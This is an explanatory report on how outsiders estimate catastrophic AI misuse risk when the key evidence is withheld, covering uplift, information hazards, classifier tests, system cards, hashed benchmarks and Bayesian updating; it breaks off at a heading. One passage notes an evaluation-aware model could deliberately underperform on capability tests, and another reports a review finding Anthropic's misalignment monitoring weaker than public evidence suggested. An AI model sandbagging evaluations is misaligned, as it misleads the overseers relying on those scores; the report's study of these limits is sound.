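# Estimating catastrophic misuse risk from AI without direct access to hazardous material

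## What is being estimated and what the analyst does not see

Catastrophic misuse of AI means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on essential computer networks. AI companies, governments, academics and professional forecasters all try to estimate how likely this is, because the answer affects which models a company can safely release and which safeguards are justified. Most of them lack direct access to the most relevant evidence. Governments classify text, data and test output detailed enough to help someone cause mass harm, and companies keep it private. This report calls such information hazardous material and never uses the phrase for physical substances. An outside analyst, meaning anyone who estimates the risk without seeing that material, has to rely on secondhand evidence such as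 scores, summaries, redacted reports and statements from experts who have seen more.

### Three factors

A simple formula sits under most of these estimates, whether or not the estimator writes it down:

annual risk ≈ attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success is catastrophic

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, that one attempt in twenty succeeds, and that one success in five is catastrophic. The annual risk is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a thousand. Because the factors multiply, doubling two of them quadruples the risk, and a single factor near zero keeps the risk low.

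Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a close variant. Their last factor is the average harm per successful attack, so their product is expected harm per year instead of a probability. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI to isolate AI's contribution. Both versions need a numerical threshold for "catastrophic". California's AI safety law, SB-53, sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, so a probability estimated under his definition can't sensibly be compared with one estimated under SB-53's.

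AI may raise any of the three factors. More people may try once it looks feasible, and those who try may succeed more often. People who already have the expertise may also aim for something worse. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressing this last worry.

Righetti's model covers individuals, or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic, and it changes two of the factors at once. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates capable of the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps attackers plan. The number of people who could carry out an attack without the authorities stopping them then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that everyone except trained biologists becomes twice as likely to try, and leaves the chance that an attack "takes off" at about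 20%. The annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Risk rises sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less inclined to try than trained biologists. The ranges are very wide, running from 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% estimate.

AI's effect on the second factor is usually called uplift. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly provides no uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means AI gave no help. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite,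 which the paper treats as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

An uplift ratio alone does not determine the risk. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raising it from 30% to 60% are both an uplift of 2, but the second adds 300 times as much to the chance of success. Test scores are even less direct evidence of risk. If graders score attack plans twice as high when the writers had AI, twice as many attacks would not necessarily succeed. Transformer quotes Anthropic admitting that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

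Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers use it with particular attention to whether the added capability creates risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain from access to AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept poorly defined and recommends measuring success at many points along a laboratory procedure rather than giving one yes-or-no verdict. In cyber risk, the word can also refer to the number of attacks, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports uplift in the volume of attacks separately from uplift in their efficacy. To interpret a company's claim of "low uplift", a reader therefore needs to know which kind of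 uplift the company measured and against what baseline.

### Almost nothing to check against

People who estimate catastrophic misuse risk almost never learn whether they were right. In biology, Anterola and colleagues point out, none of the three factors is observable: the number of sophisticated attacks per year is effectively zero, no one has watched an attacker complete the full sequence, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Analysts therefore cannot back-test a biological risk model by running it on past years and comparing its output with what happened. Its inputs are expert judgements rather than measurements, however carefully they are organised.

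Cyber risk is different in kind because there is a large record of incidents. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, so analysts will discover if their estimates of attack frequency are badly wrong. Even so, the estimate of worldwide damage that Anterola and colleagues use ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Most of the recorded incidents are also ordinary crime, so they are probably a weaker guide to catastrophes than to how often attacks are attempted and succeed.

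There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks of any size in history, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer. The deadliest in modern US history, a series of poisoned letters in 2001, killed five people. Batalis notes that attacks may be rare because people lack the knowledge or because hardly anyone who has it wants to use it, and that the number of attacks is not enough to tell which. AI that spreads knowledge would matter a great deal in the first case and much less in the second.

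Waiting to see whether such an epidemic occurs does little to show which of Righetti's two figures, 0.15% and 1.0% a year, is right. The chance of ten years without one is 98.5% if the lower figure is right and still about 90% if the higher one is, so a decade without one barely favours the lower figure. Fifty such years would favour it by only about three to two, and AI systems will have changed greatly long before then.

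### Dangerous ideas and dangerous data

Because there are so few outcomes to learn from, estimates depend more on the details of what AI systems can do, and the analyst can't see many of those details. People justify withholding them with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard, which his *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that this is a risk of harm rather than a certainty. The person at risk is usually someone other than the one who learns the information.

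Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb. A sufficiently prepared developer might have needed only the idea. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which someone does damage just by drawing attention to a possibility that is already public. For example, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

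The danger of a piece of information also depends on who gets it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that information has overtaken physical materials as the main security concern in biology, and that the same fact can be dangerous if a hostile state learns it but useless to a lone terrorist. They compare the information an attacker needs to a puzzle, in which a piece is worth more when few others are missing and the hardest piece to find is worth the most.

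Secret data and secret ideas affect an outside analyst's estimate differently. An analyst who lacks the data can still set up the problem, name the uncertain factor and give it a wide range. But if the analyst lacks the idea, they may not know that a route to harm exists, and will then leave it out of the estimate without any sign that something is missing.

### Why the material stays out of view

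The law is the most obvious reason analysts don't see some of the evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts, one who works in government says that anyone who writes a document using secret sources must follow the rules attached to them, and that a contractor who discovers a new vulnerability during government work has to classify it, even though it was the contractor's own idea. Another interviewee complains that companies that vet orders for synthetic DNA get only part of the government's list of worrying sequences. These companies therefore lack some of the evidence they need to assess the risk of an order.

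US policy since 1985 has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, so classification covers less of biology than one might expect. Authors, journals and research institutes therefore do much of the withholding. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, sets out a procedure for this. Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a high combined score can mean publishing without the sensitive methods or data.

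Redaction of this sort can mislead. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which two papers reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The researchers obtained permission to leave out its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers but also limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Anyone who relied on the papers in the meantime would have overestimated the danger.

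Professional norms further limit what the analyst sees, because there is much hazardous material that specialists choose not to produce. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell newcomers to use well-known historical examples rather than brainstorm new ways of causing harm. They consider a weapon design that others will rediscover in ten years, in a period of concern lasting thirty years. Publishing it today lengthens the world's exposure from twenty years to thirty, which raises that design's contribution to the risk by half. The benefit of publishing is often small by comparison, because the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air, don't depend on knowing the design.

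Unlike biosecurity, computer security has a custom of attacking systems on purpose and publishing the findings after giving the vendor some time, often about 90 days. *Biosecurity culture, computer security culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference to the fact that a software company can issue a fix, whereas biology has no vendor and a specific fix can take years. An outside analyst can therefore expect a much richer public record on cyber risk than on biological risk, for reasons unrelated to which is more dangerous.

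The last reason is that some people prefer not to read detailed accounts of how to kill large numbers of others. The closest category in Bostrom's typology is the evocation hazard, in which a vivid description triggers unwelcome mental states that a dry account of the same event would not. This obstacle is the easiest to get around, because a colleague can often rewrite the material in flat language and keep most of what an estimate needs.

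Experts disagree about whether this caution is worth its drawbacks. One person 80,000 Hours interviewed suspects that colleagues' accounts of the threat contain severe mistakes that nobody can identify, because too few people see the details. Another would disclose things publicly only when absolutely necessary. A third says that secrecy leads people to underestimate some risks and overestimate others. This seems the safest assumption for an outsider, since the fact that information is secret is poor evidence of whether a risk is higher or lower than it appears.

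### The ladder of access

How much of the material an analyst sees depends on the job, and the jobs form a rough ladder.

Government testers with security clearances have the most access. The US testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements with them allow for work in classified settings, the natural place for nuclear questions. Testers there can compare a model's raw answers with secret intelligence about who might want to use them. But even these testers never see an attack, and they mostly rely on proxy tests, which are harmless tasks whose results are meant to indicate performance on a dangerous one. They must also judge how far written help can replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by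 doing and find hard to write down. How much protection the need for that skill still gives is disputed.

Staff at the AI company come next. They have the unguarded model, the full transcripts and every internal result, so their view of the second factor may be as good as the government's, but they lack its intelligence. Transformer reports that in a 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed its "limited understanding of the threat actors" partly to restrictions on access to information. Company staff and anyone with less access largely have to guess the number of attempts.

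A contracted reviewer is an outside specialist whom the company hires to probe a model or check the company's conclusions. The reviewer may see hazardous output first hand, but probably only from the work the contract covers. The company decides how much time the reviewer gets and what else to show. The reviewer can find fault with the tests the company shows, but has little chance of noticing that the company ran another test and left it out.

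Vaccaro and colleagues observe that many closed testing campaigns reach the public only as terse summaries in system cards, with little about the method and almost no way to repeat the work. These summaries rarely include a baseline for what people could do with ordinary tools, and without one readers cannot calculate uplift. Companies also often use proprietary tests, and Anterola and colleagues note that this leaves readers no easy way to verify that a model stayed below a danger threshold.

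In the United States, the gap between analysts with the most access and those with the least widened during 2026. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the details were removed within a week. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, although it continued testing them internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government finished a new testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say whether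 a company took part. In November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the government has published no result for a model, readers now cannot tell whether it tested the model or whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

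## What closed tests let outsiders learn

Some results of closed tests reach the public after the people who hold them remove whatever they consider dangerous, secret or commercially sensitive. The published results often support a narrower conclusion than they first seem to. Nuclear weapons are an unusually well-documented example.

### A year of nuclear testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's model Claude in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. Anthropic couldn't have done this well alone because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

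The NNSA then wrote a list of risk indicators, features that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not hand over classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of synthetic ones, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels against the right answers, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

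In August 2025, Anthropic publicly reported that, on the synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% correctly overall. It therefore passed 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described this error as harmless conversations marked harmful, and later corrected the story.

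Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful for a 5.2% miss rate to produce a 3.8% overall error rate. The harmful share of real traffic is far lower, since most people who ask about nuclear matters are presumably students, engineers or people following the news. On such traffic, a classifier that never flagged anything would also be more than 96% accurate.

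A test with no false alarms also doesn't rule out a large number of them in use. Suppose the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. If it then screened a million nuclear conversations, 100 of them dangerous (again, invented numbers), it would raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching 95 real cases.

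When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a decent blind check, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the red teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

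None of these figures measures the underlying risk. The NNSA's staff spent a year learning how much Claude could help someone who wanted a weapon, and their findings on this stayed secret. The published percentages describe how well a filter recognises a type of conversation, and they could be identical whether Claude's unfiltered answers were useless or alarming. They also don't show how many people have tried to get such help. The decision to build a filter is poor evidence of danger too, since a cautious company might want one even if the risk were low. An analyst can reasonably conclude that the filter will usually catch the kinds of question the NNSA anticipated, but it is much less clear how it performs when someone disguises the question.

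In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security specialists. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that participants thought companies would struggle to design tests or set meaningful danger thresholds without realistic detail about threats. They therefore left weapons design aside and discussed the security of civilian materials and facilities, which they could do without classified information. They also judged that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, not the knowledge. If they are right, the secret evidence matters less to the overall risk than its secrecy suggests. The Forum calls these findings preliminary, and they don't include what the NNSA found.

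### What system cards disclose about biology

In biology, the main public document is usually the company's own system card. OpenAI's card for its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, places both at the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and at the more serious "Critical" threshold for cyber. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the biological tests for the High threshold and rose slightly on those for the Critical threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label in biology, but isn't confident of that.

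Part of the doubt arises because OpenAI reported in the same card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being aware that it was under evaluation. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, so a lower score might mean less ability or more concealment. Someone with the full transcripts has some chance of telling which, but a reader of the card has only the score and the company's interpretation of it.

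Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's categories, Anthropic said in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, but called the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". Both statements can be true if safeguards prevent most people from using the capability, or if few people would try. In that case, the low risk estimate is largely a judgement about safeguards and attackers, and the capability tests can't confirm it.

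Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that until April 2026 these filters had not run on traffic from its contractors, a total of 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller and better-identified group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight. Still, anyone estimating the risk during those eleven months who assumed the filters covered all traffic was wrong and had no way to find out.

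Companies also refer to results without publishing them. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strict biological filters by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei gave no figures there. The filters seem to put the company at a disadvantage, because they block legitimate work often enough that biologists joke about them and competitors use them to promote their own products. That makes it more likely that Amodei believes the results are worrying, but it doesn't show how large the uplift was.

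### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, but said it had not established that the model needed them. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies have since extended this reasoning to cyber risk. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

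When a company says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it means only that the evidence did not meet its standard for dismissing the danger. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. If a company requires 95% confidence that a model is safe, it will use the same words whether it thinks the chance of a dangerous capability is 6% or 90%. A company with a laxer standard would start using them at a higher probability.

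When a company says it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, how much an outsider can learn from that depends on how hard the tests are. Suppose an analyst starts out 20% confident that a model has the capability, and that any model with it would pass a certain test. If 80% of harmless models would also pass, a pass raises the analyst's confidence only to about 24%. If just 5% of harmless models would pass, it rises to about 83%. The company could make the same announcement in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know how often harmless models pass, and companies rarely publish enough to work that out.

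This problem tends to grow as models improve, because the tests become easier for them. Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, than in earlier assessments. Axios quotes the company as explaining that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. A company in this position may be unable to rule out danger either because the model has become dangerous or because the tests are too easy to measure further gains.

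Even a confident finding that a model has crossed a threshold covers only what the model can do, not how many people would try to misuse it. Risk also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers, falls below 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

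### Thresholds that don't line up

Another difficulty is that companies mean different things by "threshold." Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in the safety policies that three companies had in force in 2026.

| Policy | What the threshold covers | Compares with a world without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Yes |
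| OpenAI, High | Removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Carrying out advanced attacks on hardened targets with little or no human direction | No |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if existing tools already did the same job. Anthropic deferred setting a cyber threshold in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for cyber capabilities. When only one company announces that a model has crossed its threshold, another company's model may be just as capable.

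Anterola and colleagues tried to convert these policies into a shared minimum standard. They could produce illustrative figures for cyber, in dollars of expected harm, but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any number. They used the method to identify what evidence was missing instead, and stopping there seems sensible. Nobody has worked out how to convert between Anthropic's "CB-1 likely crossed" and OpenAI's "High", so an outsider who treats them as the same measurement is making an unsupported assumption.

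### Risk models without numbers

Companies could help outsiders by publishing their risk models with the hazardous detail redacted, but few publish much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. On each criterion, 0% means the policy does not mention the matter and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

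On risk modelling (working out how a capability could lead to harm), Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

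Information hazards can explain why a company would remove technical detail from a scenario, but they are a much weaker explanation for leaving out the probabilities. Knowing that a company puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, with a range, gives an attacker essentially no help. Companies may have other reasons for withholding their estimates, such as legal liability or the fear that readers will take a rough guess for a measurement. Whatever the reason, outside analysts have no company number to examine or disagree with.

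SaferAI's ratings cover what companies wrote in their policies, not what they do, so a company with good private practice and a sparse document would score badly. A company can also do less than its policy says. xAI committed in its policy to share test results but released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling and colleagues also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, one of the companies it rated. The ratings are most useful as a measure of how little outsiders could learn from the published policies in 2025.

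### When a reviewer sees the withheld part

An outside reviewer can sometimes read both the full and redacted versions of a document and report whether the redactions matter. Most public examples so far concern misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, rather than misuse by people. They still show how redaction can affect an estimate.

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which dated from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards and training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling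 out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version could also have concluded that the risk was low, but with too much confidence in the monitoring. That mistake would matter later, because an argument based on models' limited ability stops holding as they improve, while good monitoring might continue to help. The case shows that a redacted report can mislead readers about why a conclusion is correct, though a single case can't establish that withheld material usually makes things look worse.

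The terms of a review affect how useful it is to outsiders. Anthropic could veto this review and redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing, and that after its comments they changed some wording but no conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. Anthropic could redact such information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing parts. The review concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

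METR said that some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk were redacted from its accompanying study of AI research at Anthropic, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore know roughly where important information is missing and can widen their estimates there. By contrast, METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies, that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement reveals almost nothing that a company needs to keep secret, and it would be just as useful in a report on biological misuse, where redactions are likely to be heavier.

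### Government tests nobody can read

Semafor reported that in August 2026 US officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish the new framework for testing advanced models. Most of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

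The secrecy may also reduce testing. The scheme is voluntary, and people in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not join because they know too little about it. Unless outsiders know which companies the government briefed, they can't use a company's participation or absence to judge whether it is careful or has something to hide.

Outsiders could partly make up for the exclusion of open models, since anyone with enough computing power can download and test one. But they would need a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing such a set would itself spread hazardous material.

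### Scoring answers without revealing them

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way around this, based on how websites store passwords. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string. A website can therefore store only the hash of a password and check a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the two hashes.

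In a hashed benchmark, or hashmark, each expert writes questions and sends them to an auditor with hashed answers. The other experts independently answer the same questions and hash their answers too. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough hashes match, which confirms that the experts agree without revealing their answers. The auditor then publishes those questions in plain text with the hashed answers. Anyone can test a model by giving it the questions, hashing its answers and counting the matches. If an answer doesn't match, the tester learns only that it was wrong.

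A hashmark works only for questions with one exact answer. "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia" produce unrelated hashes, so a model that gives the right answer in slightly different words scores zero. A hashmark also can't be used to grade plans, explanations or troubleshooting advice, which may be where a capable model helps most.

Answers also have to be hard to guess. An attacker can answer a yes-or-no question at once by hashing both options. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which could take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed a list of a thousand candidates takes about 17 hours and a list of a million nearly two years, although an attacker with a hundred cores could finish the longer list in a week. A language model makes guessing more efficient. Suppose it rarely gets an answer right at the first attempt but usually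 does within a hundred. The attacker can then check all hundred against the benchmark in under two hours and usually find the right answer, which the model alone could not reliably identify.

Publishing only the total score wouldn't solve this because, as Bricman points out, an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed. The questions are also visible, and seeing what experts consider worth asking could alert an attacker to possibilities they had overlooked. The protocol also can't make a model answer honestly, so a low score could come from a model that withholds correct answers.

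Newer designs hide more information. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes running a test inside secure hardware that hides the questions from the model's developer and the model from the evaluator. The hardware releases only aggregate scores, and the evaluator then shuts the environment down. Outsiders can't see the questions or try answers one by one, so guessing becomes much harder. The public would get a score that the developer could not easily have trained its model to achieve, but would have to trust the evaluator that the questions were worth asking.

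## How far to trust a claim whose evidence is withheld

Trust in an evaluator whose questions nobody else can read can be a matter of degree. An outside analyst can treat "we have evidence we cannot show you" as testimony, much as a juror treats a witness's account, and work out how far it should shift an estimate.

### Updating on testimony

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply with odds:

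posterior odds = prior odds × (chance that the source would make the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the source would make it if it is false)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could significantly help a novice make a weapon. A biosecurity organisation then announces that it has evidence of this but can't publish it. The analyst judges that there was a 90% chance of this announcement if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and the analyst's belief rises to 25%.

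The hardest number to estimate is the 0.3, the chance that the organisation would make the claim if it were false. It might do so because it misread an experiment, because its test was easier than the real task, or because it gains from exaggerating. If the analyst puts this chance at 3%, the claim raises their belief to 77%, but at 60% it raises it to only 14%. When the evidence is withheld, the analyst has to estimate this chance from what is known about the source.

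A specific claim is better evidence than a vague one. An organisation could announce that a model "raises serious concerns" after almost any result, so the likelihood ratio for that statement is close to 1. A claim that twice as many novices finished a specified task with the model as without it is harder to make falsely, because someone may eventually see the data.

A source's silence is also evidence if the source was free to speak. In the example, the organisation would stay quiet 10% of the time if the model were dangerous and 70% of the time if it weren't, so its silence should lower the analyst's estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.6%. But if a contract or a classification rule would have kept the organisation quiet in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%.

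### Two claims from one study

Suppose a second organisation makes the same announcement, and the analyst considers it equally reliable. If each organisation ran its own trial without knowing the other's result, the analyst multiplies by 3 again, and the odds become 9:9, or 50%. But if both relied on the same unpublished study, the second would have repeated the claim whether or not the study was right. The second announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the analyst's estimate stays at 25%. An outsider who has read only the two announcements can't tell which case applies.

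The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), worked out the general condition. Take a hypothesis H that expert X believes. Learning that a second expert, Y, also believes H multiplies the odds by a further factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as likely to share X's belief when it is false as when it is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence, and Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The same applies to someone who adopts only 40% of X's opinions, if they adopt true and false ones at the same rate.

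A second expert who agrees with the first can add evidence in two ways. The second expert might reach the same conclusion separately, such as through a different experiment, or might check the first expert's reasons for missed flaws and agree only after finding none. A reviewer who reads the hidden study can therefore strengthen the case even though there is still only one study. If the reviewer would endorse a sound study 90% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time, an endorsement raises the probability that the study is sound from 25% to 40%. The endorsement is weaker evidence than a second trial would be, but much stronger than someone repeating the study's press release.

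Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is hard to fault when the two probabilities are equal, so an outside analyst mainly needs to know how often they are. Experts usually choose whom to rely on, and a careful expert's choice is some evidence that the person chosen is reliable. Still, when a handful of people share documents that nobody else may read, it seems generous to assume much independence without being told how each of them reached the conclusion.

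### What a novice can still check

Goldman was addressing a broader problem, which is how a novice who can't judge the subject matter can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Many specialists are in the same position when evidence is withheld, since even an excellent microbiologist can't assess a trial without seeing it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and secrecy affects some of them much more than others.

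Secrecy most limits what a novice can learn from the experts' arguments. A novice often can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a modest sign of greater expertise, although a polished speaker can fake it. The sign becomes nearly useless when the evidence is secret, because critics can't rebut what they haven't seen and the people making the claim can't answer objections without revealing the evidence. An outsider can still check whether the conclusion would follow if the hidden evidence were as described. For example, an organisation with secret proof of a model's capability also relies on assumptions about attackers, which it can usually state publicly.

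Agreement among experts is the second kind of evidence, but it helps only when the outsider knows how they came to agree, which secrecy tends to hide.

Other experts' appraisals are a better guide when evidence is withheld. Readers can still check degrees and professional posts, although these reflect general competence rather than the quality of one hidden study. Readers can learn more from an independent reviewer who has access to the withheld material and can publish an unfavourable verdict. METR had such access when it read Anthropic's unredacted risk report.

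Secrecy interferes least with evidence about the interests of the people making a claim. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader should therefore give less weight to favourable reports sponsored by drug companies, and probably extra weight to unfavourable ones. AI companies' interests are harder to interpret because a claim that a product is dangerous can invite regulation but also advertise the product's capabilities. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example when researchers overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Counting how many experts in the field agree then makes the error worse.

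Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust them. A novice can't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. A source that withholds its evidence can build a track record in the same way if the evidence eventually comes out. That rarely happens with claims about catastrophic misuse, so a source can be wrong for decades without its reputation suffering.

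A source can make its record somewhat easier to check by publishing a hash of the withheld document, made with the same one-way function used for hashed benchmarks. When the document comes out, anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published. The hashed text has to include a long random string, or outsiders may guess the text. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz recounts that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on an unreleased Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title without such a string on 29 November 2026. By the next morning someone had recovered the title. Even a well-made hash proves only that the source had the document, not that the document is correct.

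### Why secrecy persuades

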